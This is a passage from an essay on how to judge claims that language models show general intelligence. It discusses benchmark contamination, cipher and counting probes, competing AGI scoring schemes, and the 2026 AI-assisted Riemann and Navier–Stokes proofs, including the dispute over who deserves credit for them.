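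A simpler approach is to keep finding new questions. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT do this for mathematics with MathArena, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). They test models on recent competitions and research papers, and add Project Euler puzzles every week. For one Hungarian competition, they submitted a model's solutions to the official jury, which graded them without knowing that an AI had written them. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026, so GPT-4's zero on Project Euler doesn't show what models can do now. In the same tests, however, models still frequently claim to prove false statements.

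### Sparks and embers

Comparing a model's results on old and new problems can show that it has memorized answers, but not how it fails when it hasn't. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) considered what a language model's training should make it good and bad at. They reasoned that a model trained by autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the words before it, would do better when the task was common and when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even if neither should matter. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

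One task used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. To decode the message, you move every letter back by the same number. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, but neither is harder to decode. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 the shift each time and gave it the same sentence in both ciphers:

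| Shift | Coded sentence | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Jryy, vg jnf abg rknpgyl cynaarq sebz gur ortvaavat. | Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning. |
| 12 | Iqxx, uf ime zaf qjmofxk bxmzzqp rday ftq nqsuzzuzs. | Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet. |

The first answer is correct. The second has the right number of words, and "not" is in the right place, but otherwise GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence with little connection to the code.

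GPT-4 also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. The researchers could test this without seeing the training data because they could estimate from other text which tasks and sentences were common.

They chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to make mistakes, so the 13% doesn't show how reliable it is in general, just as the unicorn didn't. The difference between 51% and 13% is more informative because the rule was the same in both cases.

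Bubeck accepted the findings but disputed the conclusions. That is reasonable up to a point, because people also use context to guess words when they decode a message, and a system can be bad at ciphers and good at many other things. GPT-4 also got some of the unlikely messages right. But a patient person who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12. GPT-4's failure to do so in the example weakens the case for inferring a general ability from one impressive success.

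In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy's team tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It did much better on the cipher than earlier models but showed the same pattern, with accuracy ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. On several rare tasks, o1 did almost as well as on the common versions. It made acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, though it generated far more hidden reasoning text to do so. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 was clearly worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order. They concluded that any sparks of AGI "continue to be accompanied by embers of autoregression".

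Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, ran a newer test of this kind on 205 models. They gave each model a row of identical items, such as the letter *a* repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were, a question that leaves nothing to look up or remember. They lengthened the row and recorded the length beyond which the model no longer gave the exact number most of the time. Among the models whose limit they could determine, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627.

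Many of the wrong answers were round numbers or were off by exactly 100. McCoy and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-4, which counted 29 letters as 30, a more common number in text. Reasoning solved many of o1's problems, but it hasn't solved this one. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the limit was zero, although the models typically generated 224 times as much text with reasoning on.

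Dai and Fan's result shows that good scores on hard benchmarks don't guarantee success at every easier task. Counting commas is not an important skill, though, and they don't claim that a model needs it for long, complicated work. The result also partly supports Rogers, because they could measure the limit in closed models but had to use six models with public weights to study what happened to the count inside.

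### What happens to the questions

Marcus had also repeated Ernest Davis's claim that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training data. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, investigated how much test material researchers had given the company. They found 212 relevant papers reporting tests of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between November 2022 and October 2023. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what users typed. Users could opt out, but Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any of the researchers had.

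Those 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to possible training. The figure is rough because when a paper didn't specify how much of a dataset was used, the reviewers generally assumed all of it. It also counts samples OpenAI *could* have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows what it did with them. If it did train on them, they may have been unusually helpful, since researchers had typed them in with instructions and sometimes the correct answers.

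The same policy exempted questions sent through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets other software use the models. According to Rogers, this exemption dates from March 1, 2023, and the company could still use anything it had received earlier. So when Marcus wrote his post later that month, researchers could test GPT-4 without letting OpenAI train on their questions, provided they got access to the interface and trusted the company to follow its policy.

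Marcus's point is strongest for public benchmarks because, as Rogers points out, one careless researcher can spoil a benchmark for everyone, and a developer can download a public one anyway. It is much weaker when testers write new questions and keep them private.

### Models that disappear

Even a careful test is of limited use if nobody can repeat it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and argued in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* that nobody would be able to reproduce such work. A researcher who got a different result with a newer model couldn't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models were different.

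After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could apply to keep using Codex, but it decided whom to approve and offered access only "for a limited period of time". It also kept fixed versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available to testers, but at that time for only three months each, less time than many papers spend in peer review.

Versions of the same model can differ a lot. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognize prime numbers, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that lets researchers choose an exact version of a closed model, promises to keep it available for a reasonable time, and gives them good reason to trust that promise.

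## Definitions, scores and proofs in later claims of AGI

Marcus complained in 2023 that an "early" and "incomplete" AGI could mean almost anything. In October 2025, he and 32 co-authors published a definition that comes with a score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities.

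They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that most major IQ tests now follow. Psychologists arrived at it by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities, made each worth 10%, and scored GPT-4 and its 2025 successor, GPT-5:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
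|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, English usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding other minds | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
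| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently, without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for storing new memories fit Bubeck's own view of GPT-4, which he had called a lowercase AGI partly because it forgot everything between sessions. The zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 for reasoning is harder to reconcile with what he said. Their reasoning category includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, and Bubeck had found GPT-4's grasp of other people's thoughts indistinguishable from an adult's.

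The scale does address Marcus's calculator example, since a calculator might score a few points for arithmetic and none for anything else. But it sets no score at which a system counts as an early AGI, so two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether 27% is a spark of AGI or a failing grade.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that anyone can give a model by hand, using better questions as these become available, rather than a fixed test. This is a sensible way to protect against contamination, though two examiners may well arrive at different totals. Contamination matters more for some abilities than for others. One of their sample questions is about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. A model has that piece of general knowledge even if it memorized the answer, whereas memorizing the answer to a reasoning puzzle doesn't show that it can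 reason.

### Adding up the scores

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging scores across abilities because strong abilities can then make up for weak ones. A model could look fairly general while being unable to remember anything new. In people, the abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory.

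Fourati's alternative uses the generalized mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, this is

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives the weak scores more influence. A model that scores 90 and 10 on two abilities has an ordinary average of 50, but the result falls to 30 as *p* approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and to 18 when *p* is −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. The result is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He prints GPT-5's ordinary average as 58%, although the ten scores in the table add up to 57%.

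This measure is very strict. A model with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would have an ordinary average of 90%, but Fourati's method would give it less than 40%. A single zero would also make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on the size of that constant, and would have been 8% if the constant were a thousand times smaller.

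Fourati supports the method by pointing out that 24% is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on it.

The match is weak support, since there is no reason to expect percentages on two different scales to agree. Fourati is right that full marks in mathematics can't make up for an inability to learn. But no experiment could show whether 24% or 57% is the correct figure, so some of the vagueness Marcus complained about remains in the choice of formula.

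The patterns inside language models are also hard to interpret. The numbers inside a model can be used to estimate facts about the world, such as where a city is, and some people take this as a sign of intelligence. In 2024 Patrick Altmeyer and colleagues found similar patterns in much simpler methods, including random projections and matrix decompositions, which nobody considers intelligent. They argued that such patterns are not evidence of AGI. If they are right, access to GPT-4's internals would have helped researchers study it but would not have settled whether it counted as AGI.

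### Has AGI arrived?

In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had both led research at Google, argued in the magazine Noema that AGI was already here. Their best argument was a comparison with ENIAC. The 1945 machine was primitive, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the language models of 2023 as the first examples of AGI.

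Marcus and Ernest Davis rejected the claim in a reply that month. One weakness of the comparison is that ENIAC was general because it could carry out many kinds of calculation, whereas a language model will attempt almost any task but may get it wrong. Attempting every task isn't enough to meet the definition in Marcus's later book, which requires human-level flexibility.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had much better models to cite when they addressed the question in Nature in February 2026. They inferred general intelligence from the breadth of what the models do well. People judge each other much the same way, without inspecting brains or asking for a list of everything someone has read. But no person can memorize a large part of the internet, so breadth is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a language model.

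Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro answered that success on benchmarks is not the same as flexibility in the real world. This argument would apply even if a model's training data were entirely public, and outsiders can test it by giving a model unfamiliar work. That makes it a better argument than the one from 2023, but better models could prove it wrong. It still needs a standard for how much flexibility is enough, since people often cope badly with unfamiliar situations too.

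### Bubeck's theorem test

In March 2023, Bubeck suggested a test that seemed to avoid these arguments. He said that proving new theorems would be an unambiguous demonstration, and he named the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. Mathematicians have a good estimate of how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis would put a tight limit on the error in that estimate. Formally, it is a claim about the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which Riemann extended to complex numbers. The claim is that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½.

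On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his website that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with Claude. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes the statement. Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Instead, he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof.

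The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, two separate tools were used to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers verified the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

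None of this required access to Claude or its training data. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude could not have remembered a proof. The crank in Marcus's post would deserve credit for a result like this even while refusing to explain where it came from.

It is less clear how much credit the AI deserves. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search, starting in an easier setting, and that he credits Claude with an important idea near the end. Human guidance mattered less in OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results that October. Torres cites a Quanta report that most of them came from a single prompt.

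The proof also shows how much Bubeck's test differs from the definition Marcus signed. Under that definition, GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, so proving the Riemann hypothesis could not have earned any more. An AI can prove something no one had managed to prove in 167 years and still score well below 100% because it can't keep new memories.

### Where the Navier–Stokes proof came from

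A checked proof can leave a different question open, as with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations that September. The equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with a Lean version that anyone can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof, using a model that was not available to the public.

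Mathematicians could confirm that the proof was correct long before they could learn much from it. The written version is 166 pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that an argument must give people understanding to count as a proof. It is reasonable to want understanding from mathematics, but it is a poor test of the AI, because the argument the AI found is valid whether or not anyone can follow it.

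The dispute is over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year working with Alpöge on closely related problems. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and put their unpublished drafts into Codex. Willison (2026) compares their account with OpenAI's in a blog post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The two mathematicians had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI says that it heard rumors on September 1 that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that it then set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents took about 88 hours to solve Navier–Stokes and another 17 hours to produce the Lean version.

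Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), the company denied that its researchers or agents had accessed the pair's private data. At first, however, it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no proof that the model trained on the pair's unpublished work.

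The Lean code would look the same wherever the idea came from, so it can't show whether the model worked out the approach for itself or learned it from published research. Buckmaster credits the basic idea to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for years. If the model did learn from the drafts, the proof would be just as correct but much weaker evidence that the model can come up with new ideas.

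Ernest Davis made a similar charge in 2023, when the worry was that test questions would lose their value. The new worry was that a model might absorb unpublished research. Only OpenAI can search its training data for the answer, and it is a party to the dispute, so Marcus's demand for access is very hard to dismiss in this case.

Alpöge and Buckmaster later announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, on the same day as the Riemann announcement, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Unlike OpenAI's proof, theirs does not rely on an outside force acting on the fluid. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that OpenAI's version seems eligible for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole.

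### Marcus on the proofs

Marcus again objected to OpenAI's secrecy when the company released its hundreds of results in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that outsiders knew nothing about the system's design, its training or how often it had failed. He wrote that it could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean "with no generality whatsoever". This argument is more careful than the one in his 2023 post. He doesn't deny that the results are correct or that the system might be general, but he argues that no one outside OpenAI could tell whether it is.

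His response to the Riemann proof six weeks later hardly mentions secrecy. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AGI has arrived, arguing that AGI would not have needed a human mathematician to guide the process. This standard is too strict, since doctoral students also need guidance and nobody doubts their general intelligence.

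Marcus is more persuasive when he argues that mathematics is unusual. Lean can check whether a proof is right, and Mathlib contains more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison understates what Claude can do, since it can also write software and discuss most subjects, but the method that produced the proof may likewise lead to little outside mathematics.

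Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, expects the method to spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his prediction that it will make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky both think that reliable checking made the difference, but they disagree about how much important work can be checked this way. Programmers can test software within seconds, but a company may wait years to learn whether its strategy was good, and even then it won't know how the alternatives would have turned out.
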